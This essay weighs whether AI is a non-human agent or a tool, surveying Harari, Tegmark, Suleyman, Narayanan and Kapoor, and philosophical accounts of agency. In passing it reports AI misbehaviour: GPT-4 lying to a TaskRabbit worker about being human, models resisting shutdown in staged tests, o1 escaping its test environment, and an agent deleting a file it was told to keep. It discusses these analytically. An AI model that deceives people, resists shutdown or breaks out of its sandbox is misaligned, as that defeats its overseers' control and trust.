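# Is AI a Non-Human Agent? The Claim, the Tests and What It Means for AI Risk

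## What the claim says and which systems it is about

The claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) is a non-human agent, something that makes its own decisions and acts on them, rather than a tool in human hands. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, made the claim famous. "It is not a tool. It's an agent," he said in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine *Noema*. He repeated the point to political and business leaders at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI can "learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

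This is really four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. AI organises itself. Its abilities and habits arise during training and use, without anyone putting them in piece by piece.
2. People cannot foresee the result, even when they know the design.
3. AI decides and acts without a person directing each step, and is therefore an agent.
4. The ends it acts for may differ from human ends.

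Harari holds all four. For the last he compares AI to mercenaries who win a king's war and then take his country.

Other cases show that something can have some of the four without the others. A hurricane forms without a builder and surprises forecasters, but nobody supposes that it decides anything. A chess program plays moves its programmers could not have predicted, but its only goal is the one they gave it, which is to win. An accountant makes decisions all day, mostly in pursuit of the client's goals. So an AI could be unpredictable without being an agent, and it could be an agent without wanting anything its makers did not want.

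The label "agent" might matter for risk because a system that pursues goals may work around the barriers people put in its way, while one that merely breaks down will not. It might matter for blame because the more of a decision people attribute to the AI, the less they may blame the company that built it or the person who used it.

### How a language model becomes an AI agent

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation in many layers that turns numbers standing for text into other numbers. The output depends on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Programmers write a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than writing the rules by which the model does its tasks. This method, deep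 learning, underlies nearly all the systems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, calls general-purpose AI.

Training begins with prediction. Software feeds the network a stretch of text and hides what follows, and the network computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the" and the network gives "mat" a probability of 3 per cent. If "mat" is the next word, the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They call this stage pre-training and its product a base model.

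Guessing words can yield something like ability because good guesses often depend on more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts on a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of the method for long multiplication. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that David is after the same job. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and knows. By the end of pre-training, a model can produce the words of a great many characters because its training text was full of them.

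A base model only continues documents. To make a chatbot from it, developers format the document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", insert the user's request, and let the model write the Assistant's part. This works to some extent, and a second stage of training, called post-training, makes it work well. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, which is still text prediction but on better text. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and each one is scored. The score, called the "reward", is just a number used to adjust the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

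The score can come from people's judgements of which answers they prefer or, where possible, from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the correct answer. The procedure strengthens whatever led to those three, without anyone needing to know what it was. Developers have also used this kind of training to get models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, a "chain of thought", which has made them much better at long problems. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short account for lay readers, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software.

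The description so far covers only a program that turns text into text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. An AI agent, in the industry's sense, is a system of this kind in which the model can use software tools over many steps. The developer's software gives the model a goal in plain language and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a payment service. The model produces text in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the next request. This continues until the task is complete, the system stops for input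 from a person, or it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

In ordinary use, the weights don't change during this process. Any information the system gains stays in the growing text or in notes that the scaffolding saves for later.

### Two senses of "agent"

The shortest industry definition matches that mechanism closely. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, heard it from a workshop leader at an Anthropic developer conference, after talks that all used the word "agents" repeatedly without defining it: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's engineering guide, *Building effective agents*, adds a condition about control. A system is an agent only if the model's output determines the next step, and a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

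*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version to select the 30 widely used products it catalogued. Each product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in its surroundings as well as talk, and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, a product passed the test for handling goals if it could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, without step-by-step instructions, which is a modest bar. Staufer, Feng and colleagues explained in a footnote that words such as "pursue" and "choose" were shorthand for computational processes and did not credit AI systems with human-like intentionality, consciousness or agency. They used "autonomy" to mean automation with no person in the loop, not a will.

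Computer scientists have worried about the word "agent" for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's use in AI back to 1973 and quotes a 1995 warning that it might become a "noise term". Bent proposes grading systems by their "agenticness" and leaving "agency" to the philosophers.

The philosophical meaning of "agent" is harder to pin down, though the range of meanings is fairly clear. In the broadest sense, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, as acid is when it eats into metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* remarks that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", so this sense can't distinguish AI from a printing press. In the usual philosophical sense, which is much narrower, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely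 tied to acting for a reason. If someone switches on a light intentionally and thereby alerts a burglar unintentionally, alerting the burglar still counts as their action because it resulted from something they did intentionally.

On the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. Many philosophers think this is too demanding as an account of all agency, since simple organisms seem to act without anything as elaborate as beliefs, so they allow for a more basic kind of agency. Most of these accounts involve acting for goals in some way, rather than merely having effects, but philosophers disagree about what else an agent needs.

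So a product can clearly be an AI agent even if it is an open question whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense. When companies announce a new "agent", they mean software that uses tools in a loop, but Harari means much more by the word.

### Four things the word could apply to

People on both sides often skip the question of which thing might be the agent. "AI" can refer to at least four things.

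The trained model is the set of weights, which is a very large file of numbers. One model can sit behind many products. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If models are the agents, there are rather few of them, and each runs in a vast number of places at once.

Marks and colleagues hold that a model produces "the Assistant", the character the user seems to be talking to, much as a novelist produces a character. In their view, people can discuss the Assistant's beliefs and aims, as they discuss Hamlet's, without supposing that the model has any. They leave open whether all the goal-directed behaviour comes from the character, and describe a range of views. At one end, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs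 the character and has no goals. In between, training might have given the model a crude mechanism for switching between characters, and the switching might serve some goal that none of the characters has.

The running system is the model at work on a particular task, together with its scaffolding, its tools and the text so far. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes something close to this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his account, each new conversation creates another one, so there are extremely many of them.

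The last possibility is a group. It may be a few AI agents, one of which divides a job among the others, or the whole network of machines, companies and people in which AI now operates. Harari speaks of "millions and billions of AI agents" in banks, universities and armies, and then of AI taking over human systems from within, which is a statement about something larger than any single agent.

A woman asks an AI agent to book her a weekend in Lisbon for under 600 euros. It searches for flights, finds that the cheapest has sold out, switches to another airport, picks a hotel and pays with her card. Was the woman the only agent involved?

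The trained model's weights contain no goal of getting this woman to Lisbon, although training may have left a general tendency to finish tasks. The weights are the same before she asks and after she flies home, and other people use them for unrelated tasks while she is using them.

The character does have such a goal, at least as characters have goals. It wrote that it would be glad to find her something cheap, and its later remarks fit that aim. But like Hamlet, the character cannot pay for a hotel.

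The running system can. It held her goal in its text, took a series of steps towards it, changed course when a flight sold out, and moved real money. It is an AI agent by any of the industry's definitions. The philosophical dispute is about whether it acted for a reason or only carried out a process that looks the same from outside. Suppose it also chose a flight at five in the morning because that was the only way to stay under 600 euros. She did not foresee that choice and no person made it, but it still served her goal.

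The network included an airline's pricing software, a booking site and other travellers' AI agents. The pricing software raised the fare as seats filled, the booking site may have listed hotels in an order that suited its commissions, and the other agents were competing for the same rooms. Together these determined what she paid, and possibly no person or program decided on that figure. The network certainly affected her weekend, but to call it an agent, one would have to say what goal it was acting for. That goal need not be hers, the airline's, or anything in the text of the system that made the booking.

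## The case that AI is a non-human agent

In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari starts from the claim that people decided how to use every technology before AI, however powerful it was. "Knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill," he writes. Someone holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, the owner of a printing press chooses what to print, and a government with an atom bomb chooses which city to bomb.

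Harari argues that AI breaks the pattern because it learns, changes and makes decisions by itself. In an interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, published as a transcript by The Singju Post under the title *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he gives the example of a coffee machine. A machine that makes an espresso when someone presses a button is not AI, he says, because it only follows its program. He would call the machine AI if it had watched its owner for weeks, predicted from his face and the time of day that he would like an espresso, and had one ready. It would be even more clearly AI if it also offered him a drink it had just invented, the "Bespresso".

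The third step, illustrated by the invented drink, is that AI can create new things. A gramophone could play a symphony but not compose one, and a microscope could show a cell but not design a drug. At Davos, he described AI as a knife that can "invent new kinds of knives". This step is the easiest to accept, because AI systems now produce music and scientific results that no person worked out first, whether or not one calls that creativity.

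The last step in the argument is that a chain of messages between AI systems can run from end to end without a person in it. *Nexus* describes human societies as growing by adding new kinds of link between people. Small bands depended on personal acquaintance, and later a shared story could connect strangers, as the Bible connects about 1.4 billion Catholics. A story has an effect only when a person hears it, but an AI system can read what another AI system has written and act on it. The airline's pricing software and the rival travellers' agents in the Lisbon booking are a small example. At Davos, Harari imagined a larger one, a financial system that AIs have made so complex that no human understands it. People would then be like horses, which can see someone pay gold coins for them but don't know what money is.

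Harari concludes that the danger lies in AI bureaucrats rather than Terminators. He told *Noema* that a top tax lawyer in the savannah is weaker than any lion, but inside the American legal system has more power than all the lions together. On this view, AI can gain power without a robot army because people are already giving it positions in their institutions.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main evidence that some of this has already happened comes from Myanmar, which he discusses in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia. In 2016 and 2017 conspiracy theories spreading on Facebook fuelled a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Harari says Facebook gave its recommendation software the goal of getting people to spend more time on the site, and the software learned by trial and error that hate and outrage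 did this best. When a user finished a harmless video, the software would recommend a hateful one or start playing it automatically. He cites internal Facebook research estimating that auto-play accounted for 53 per cent of all videos watched in Myanmar, and for 70 per cent of the views of one hateful video. He says the algorithm, rather than the users, was choosing what they watched.

"Trial and error" here means roughly that recommendation software of this kind estimates how likely each user is to watch, click on or share each item, puts the items with the highest scores first, and then uses what people do to improve its next estimates. The software doesn't have to represent hatred for hateful videos to score well, if people linger over them.

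Harari uses the example to argue that software now chooses what to recommend, a job only editors used to do, and that it can do this in ways nobody ordered. A printing press could not recommend the books it copied. A passage of *Nexus* quoted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* contrasts a Buddhist abbot who protected Muslims from a mob with the anti-Muslim preacher Wirathu. Harari writes that the algorithms were "the kingmakers" between such men. In his account, they could have recommended sermons on compassion, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

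The auto-play figures prove part of this, since they show that in very many cases no person picked the next video. But the figures would have looked much the same if Facebook had played videos at random. Unlike random selection, the recommender adjusted its picks towards a target. People at Facebook had set that target and had also decided to have auto-play.

People also made and promoted the posts. Amnesty International's 2022 report on Myanmar has a section on how the military and the authorities actively spread anti-Rohingya content. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent its platform "from being used to foment division and incite offline violence" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). That wording makes the platform sound like a tool that people misused, though Facebook had good reason to prefer that description.

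The Myanmar case is good evidence that software can select what millions of people see, with terrible results that its owners did not intend. But it does little to show that the software had a goal of its own, because Facebook had chosen the goal, which was time spent on the site.

### Minds, persons and species

Harari calls AI an agent without claiming that it is conscious. At Davos he said that "we have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", at least for now, and that AIs are "obviously not persons" because they have neither a body nor a mind. He added that the law could still treat them as persons. In the Spotmedia interview he separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel. His examples are AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go but felt no joy in winning, and aeroplanes, which outfly birds without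 having feathers. Although he regards the software as an agent, he told Sorkin that social media companies should be liable for what their algorithms do.

He likes to say that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", meaning one that processes information in a fundamentally different way from people. He sometimes also compares AI to an alien species. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would arrive in five years, perhaps to cure cancer but also to take control of the world. He added that the only difference was that this threat was coming from California.

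Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, uses the word more literally. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his October 2026 interview with Brian Keating, he thinks people should regard superintelligent AI as a new species rather than just a tool. He defines a species as something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, and he thinks AI can obviously do the latter. Robots that surpassed people mentally and physically could clear land, build factories and make more robots.

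This is closer to a definition of life than of a species, and it is very broad. It includes computer viruses, which preserve their code and copy themselves but which nobody expects to rule the Earth. The InternetUA report includes a better argument for Tegmark's worry, which doesn't need the definition. Suppose robots set out to cover California with data centres, and the residents try to stop them from knocking down their houses. This would go badly if the robots had goals that conflicted with the residents' needs and the power to achieve them, even if they didn't hate anyone.

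Tegmark is speaking of machines that companies are trying to build, and he thinks most AI can stay a tool. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarises his test as three properties: high intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. He fears systems that combine all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars have only one or two of these properties, so he counts them as controllable tools. Harari, by contrast, calls even Facebook's old recommendation software an "extremely primitive" agent.

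Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, used the same word for a more cheerful purpose. In a 2024 TED talk he suggested thinking of AI as something like a new digital species, though he asked his audience not to take this too literally. He was describing how people would come to live with AI as a companion. Yet *Nexus* lists him among the experts who have warned that AI could destroy civilisation. In a 2025 essay he concentrated on a different danger, AI that merely seems conscious. He feared that people would believe such systems really were conscious and start campaigning for their rights, and he urged companies not to build systems that invite this mistake.

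The three therefore disagree in substance as well as tone. Harari applies his word to systems already in use, Tegmark to a future kind of machine that he wants governments to prohibit until scientists can show it is safe, and Suleyman offers a metaphor for products he wants people to have. None of their claims requires AI to be conscious. In *A New Form Of Life*, the scientist and biotech entrepreneur William Haseltine (2026) goes further than any of them and holds that AI is already alive by any working definition drawn from biology.

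### Two senses of "decide"

Much of Harari's case depends on the word "decide", which can mean two things. In a weak sense, a system decides when it selects an output without a person choosing it. A music player on shuffle decides the next song in this sense. In a strong sense, deciding means choosing for one's own reasons, as a host does when she plays a slow song because she wants her guests to go home.

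Much of the argument needs only the weak sense. If a bank's program refuses a family a mortgage, they lose the house whether or not the program had reasons. The same is true of chains of machines with no person in them. A wave of automatic selling could wreck a market even if every program involved were mindless. Invention doesn't need the strong sense either. A program can find a Go move that is new to its human opponent by calculating which positions tend to win.

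But the weak sense does not separate AI from older inventions. A landmine selects its victim in this sense, since the soldier who buried it never chose the farmer who steps on it, although *Nexus* claims that bombs do not decide whom to kill. Governments have also handed decisions to fairly simple software. The *Australian Book Review*'s review of *Nexus* mentions Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, and partly blames politicians who delegate compassion and due diligence to an algorithm.

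Harari can fairly answer that neither the mine nor the simple program learns, which is the point of his coffee machine example. An engineer wrote the rule that sets off a mine, but nobody wrote the rule a trained network uses to pick its next word, which makes the network harder to predict and correct. Still, this is a difference in where the rule came from, and it doesn't make the rule the machine's own reason for acting. The phrase "changes by itself" also needs some care, since a language model changes mostly during training, which its developer runs.

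Harari also sometimes makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI. "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI," he told *Noema*. Taken strictly, this makes it true by definition that AI will surprise people, and leaves open which products now sold as AI qualify.

His story of the mercenaries requires the strong sense of "agent." As he told it at Davos, the Anglo-Saxons saw that Britain was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. They had their own wants before the king hired them. To be like them, AI would have to prefer something else to the job it is given.

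In the same speech he gave a second warning that is hard to reconcile with the first. He said AI "immigrants" will probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in the United States or China. An AI that is loyal to its maker is not pursuing its own interests. A country could still lose its independence, but the threat would come from the company that built the AI rather than from the AI itself.

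### The "will to survive"

Harari's boldest claim in the Davos speech was that the last four years have shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". If so, AI can have the wants that were missing from the argument, but he named no experiment. He had just said that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and he added that AIs have already learned to lie.

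An AI's lying doesn't show that it wants to survive. Even if everything that wants to survive learns to lie, things may also learn to lie for other reasons, as in Harari's own favourite example. He says that when OpenAI was testing GPT-4, the model couldn't solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it turned to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Harari says nobody told it to lie, which may be true, but the testers had given it the puzzle. The lie served their goal and had nothing to do with the model's survival.

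Evidence that an AI system has a will to survive would have to rule out more ordinary explanations of the same behaviour. One is that the system avoids being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. Staying on is then a sub-goal, a means to another goal, and the behaviour should disappear when the task is done or when switching off would help the task. Another is that the model is writing a familiar character. Its training text contains many stories in which a computer pleads for its life, and when a test reads like the opening of such a story, the model may just continue the story. If so, the behaviour should change considerably when the experimenters keep the threat but alter the wording.

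A system with a will to survive, in the sense needed to support the mercenary comparison, would act to keep itself going across unrelated tasks, without hints from the testers, and even when this interfered with the goal they had set. Researchers have reported models resisting shutdown in staged tests, but resistance alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. It would also help to know whether the system was trying to preserve its weights or the conversation, since ending a conversation doesn't delete the weights, and copying the weights to another machine doesn't continue the conversation. If the system protected one and ignored the other, researchers would have some evidence of what its supposed will was for.

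Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, states the worry more carefully, as a conditional. In remarks quoted by Fortune, he said that if people build machines that far surpass them in intelligence and have "their own preservation goals", the result will be dangerous. Harari claimed at Davos that part of this condition has already been met, but nothing else in his speech supports that claim.

### Two published objections

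Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* answers the Davos speech from a religious standpoint. The website belongs to a centre committed to human exceptionalism, and the article's author, a Christian theologian, thinks Harari gives AI human qualities because he already regards humans as a kind of computer. The article argues that if people are not algorithms, AI will never think as they do.

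This criticism applies to one passage of the speech, in which Harari responds to critics who call AI glorified autocomplete by asking his listeners whether they know where the next word in their own minds comes from. That argument depends on a likeness between people and language models, and not knowing where one's words come from is weak evidence that they come from the same sort of process. The rest of his case does not depend on the likeness. He insists that AI is alien, and a machine that thinks nothing like a human being can still reject a loan application. The article also says that he assumes AI will "experience" books and religions as humans do, although he said in the same speech that there was no evidence of AI feeling anything.

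Barcelona City Council's review of Harari's *Nexus* makes the more important objection, that he gives AI "an agency and intent that it does not actually possess". It presents the core argument of the tool view, that AI depends on goals set by humans and, without something to maximise, is about as useful as a computer showing its screensaver.

Harari's best reply is that people do set the goals, but that this doesn't make anyone safe. People set the goal in Myanmar too, but "keep them watching" left almost everything about the means open, and the means caused the harm. An AI bureaucrat could likewise refuse the wrong loans or pick the wrong targets while working towards a measure its employer chose. This reply needs only the weak sense of "decide", and it preserves most of what he says about banks, armies and social media. It doesn't support his comparison of AI to the mercenaries, because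 they took Britain for themselves.

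## The case that AI is a tool

The tool view holds that AI is an instrument whose purposes come wholly from the people who make and use it. This applies a common-sense account of technology in general to AI. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it for that. If its owner uses it to scratch his name on a park bench, that new purpose also comes from a person, and the owner is responsible for the damage.

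On this account, a tool can be complex and can do its job better than a person would. *AI and Regulation an Analysis* (2023), a philosophical preprint, compares AI systems to cranes and backhoes, which people built because they lift and dig better than people do. By the same reasoning, a computer's speed at arithmetic is no cause for alarm, because people buy computers for their speed. The preprint also argues that AI is not a single thing. Microchips, data centres, programs and phone apps serve many different purposes, and on this view it is a mistake to treat them as one entity that threatens people with extinction.

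Its boldest claim is that machines can't disobey. People can break a law or argue with it, but a machine that fails to follow its code has malfunctioned, and a malfunction isn't an action. This is plausible for a lift that stops between floors. It fits language models badly, because a model can follow its code and still not do what the user asked, as when a chatbot refuses a request or an AI agent deletes a file it was told to leave alone.

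People who call AI a tool may mean that it lacks what an agent needs (a description), that people ought to build it as a tool and keep it that way (a norm), or that it will spread and come under control much as electricity did (a prediction). They often conflate these claims, though the evidence for each is different.

### The description: what AI lacks

Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, wrote *AI is not an agent – AI is a tool* (2025) for the Oxford Internet Institute in response to Harari's remarks on *The Daily Show*. She says that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines are not currently capable of these.

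She doesn't define the four terms, but they closely match the psychologist Albert Bandura's list of the features of human agency. For Bandura, intentionality means forming a plan and committing to it, and forethought means picturing likely outcomes and letting them guide what one does now. Self-reactiveness means watching one's conduct and correcting it against a standard. Self-reflectiveness, his version of her last term, means asking whether one's thinking is sound and whether the pursuit is worth it.

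The AI agent that booked the weekend in Lisbon did something that at least resembles most of this. It planned around the total cost and changed course when a flight sold out. If the woman had asked it to criticise its own plan, it would probably have done so decently. Margaryan would presumably answer that this only resembles agency. But she offers no test for distinguishing agency from something that only resembles it, so her article gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds.

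Another problem is that the list describes adult humans. A dog that fetches its lead because it wants a walk probably doesn't reflect on whether walks are worthwhile, yet it may well have the more basic kind of agency. Harari never said that AI has the human kind, and AI may have the basic kind without it.

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They reserve real agency for "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, and they think only living things currently qualify. They class language models with tools as merely "agentic", meaning that these systems present a facade of agency. One reason they give is that such systems have no goals apart from their prompts. Another is that the models are transforming large arrays of numbers, and that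 words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing precise to the mathematics.

That second reason would also rule out people as agents, since a neuroscientist could describe a brain entirely in terms of charged particles crossing membranes, even while its owner was planning a holiday. But the classification is useful in a way that the slogan "a tool, not an agent" isn't, because it puts plain tools in a separate class, for programs that don't even seem to be agents. A language model that books flights is therefore neither a true agent nor an ordinary tool under this classification, and someone who finds both labels awkward for it may be right.

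### The norm: what people ought to build

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), the Stanford classicist and political theorist Josiah Ober and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argue that people should develop AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help them live well, individually and together. At work, they say, AI should take over dangerous and degrading tasks but mostly extend what people can do. They argue that a state income for everyone might replace lost wages but not the achievement, friendship and self-respect that people get from their jobs.

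They also think nobody should try to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. If someone did build it, using it as a tool would be wrong.

Their reason comes from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Since shuttles couldn't, he supposed that some human beings were "natural slaves", able to carry out a complicated series of actions for a master's goal but unable to judge which goals were worth having. He admitted that an observer couldn't tell a natural slave from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas think he believed in such people, despite the evidence, because his ideal community could not work without them. A company whose business depends on its machines being mere tools would have a similar motive for not looking closely at whether they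 are.

Their norm therefore depends on a description of what AI can do. They think people may use today's AI as a tool because it can pursue a goal but can't stand back and ask whether, ethically, it should. They don't rule out a future system that can. If one arrived, keeping it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake, so anyone convinced that AI was an agent in this full sense couldn't simply say that it ought to remain a tool. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, from May 2026, is a religious statement of the normative version.

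The claim that AI should stay under human control doesn't show that AI is a tool. Margaryan combines the two ideas when she presents AI as an advanced tool that "should remain firmly under human control". This advice is needed only if AI, unlike an ordinary tool, might escape human control, so it is hardly evidence that AI can't.

Arguments about the effects of calling AI an agent also fail to show whether it is one. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, written after a month of public alarm about AI safety, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of autonomous, superintelligent entities misdirects public concern and distorts policy. If that is correct, it is a good reason to choose words carefully, but true descriptions can have bad effects too.

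### The prediction: AI as normal technology

The most detailed defence of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It is mainly about how technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They argue that people and institutions will shape what AI does to society, mostly over decades, and they reject the idea of AI as "an agent in determining its future".

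They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms start using the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. A breakthrough speeds up only the first step. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, yet by one estimate it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

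Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet spotted the infection.

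Narayanan and Kapoor reject the choice between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve every action. Engineers already have many methods in between. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. They think market forces will drive the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. They cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which deployed more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence.

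The argument has two gaps that matter for Harari's case. It doesn't cover military AI, and by its own account market forces didn't keep social media's recommendation software in line with the public good. It is much harder to trace a society's troubles to a video feed than to see whose car crashed. Harari says AI is already taking decisions from people in armies and on social media, among other places, so the prediction is weakest in the areas that worry him most.

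Most of the prediction would still hold if AI agents were agents in the philosophical sense. New employees are agents, and companies still take months to trust them with anything important. Audits and limits on access work on people as well as on software. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI is a tool, and a sudden acceleration wouldn't show that it was an agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". They say they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, because they think the main obstacles to AI's impact lie outside the technology. In a footnote, they grant that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan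 (2026) made this qualification part of the main argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, where he said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were starting a research organisation, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they included the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the topics it should gather evidence on. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want society to become better at absorbing shocks instead of relying on alignment alone.

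### Accepting one version without the others

According to the guide, its economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one and reject the other. The three versions of the tool view also overlap so little that a reader can accept one without the others.

A person can think AI is a mindless tool and still expect it to spread quickly and disastrously. Almost anyone would call automatic trading programs tools, yet they are thought to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Max Tegmark argues that most AI should stay a tool, and he considers this more urgent because he doubts that it will.

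*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but grants that their policy conclusions may be correct. It gives nearly the opposite reason, that because AI is not normal, it is especially important not to slow down the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

### Who chooses the means

In the Lisbon booking, the woman chose the city and the budget, and the AI agent chose nearly everything else. In a task with hundreds of steps, the user makes a tiny share of the choices, so "the user decides" describes even less of what happens.

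The most serious difficulty for the tool view is that AI systems can devise and carry out plans. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It compares o1 to a screwdriver that thinks up a plan for getting out of its toolbox and carries it out. It also argues that engineers can't keep AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

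One reply is that a person who lets an AI choose how to do a task still sets the goal, just as a taxi passenger who lets the driver choose the route still decides the destination. On this reading, o1 did something its testers hadn't expected in order to finish a task they had set.

I think that much is right, but it does less for the tool view than it first appears to.

A taxi driver is an agent even though the passenger chooses the destination. Similarly, human purposes can still govern an AI's task, but that leaves open whether the system that picks the means is a tool.

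The reply falls short of what Ober and Tasioulas require. In their account, people use a tool only after they have settled the moral ends and means, so they must choose the goal and also set limits on how it may be pursued. A budget of 600 euros is one such limit, and a rule against lying to the hotel is another. But the user has to think of these limits beforehand, and she will miss more of them as tasks get longer. In Myanmar, Facebook gave its software a goal but set hardly any limits on how to pursue it.

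Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person can't approve every step an AI takes, because either the approver would stop checking properly or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the risks to hold companies back.

### Why tool AIs become agent AIs

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had argued nine years earlier that companies would give in to this temptation. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responded to the idea that developers could keep AI safe by having it only give advice, as a map program shows a route but doesn't drive the car. The "want" in the title stands for economic and technical pressure.

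The economic part of the argument is that a system that acts is worth more than one that only advises. A person who has to read and carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so a firm that removes that person will tend to beat one that doesn't. The technical part is that learning to act also makes a system better at thinking, because it can learn to choose which calculation to run next, which source to look up, what data to learn from and when to stop. Even a machine that only answers questions would answer them better if it could make these choices well, so its developers have a reason to make it more like an agent.

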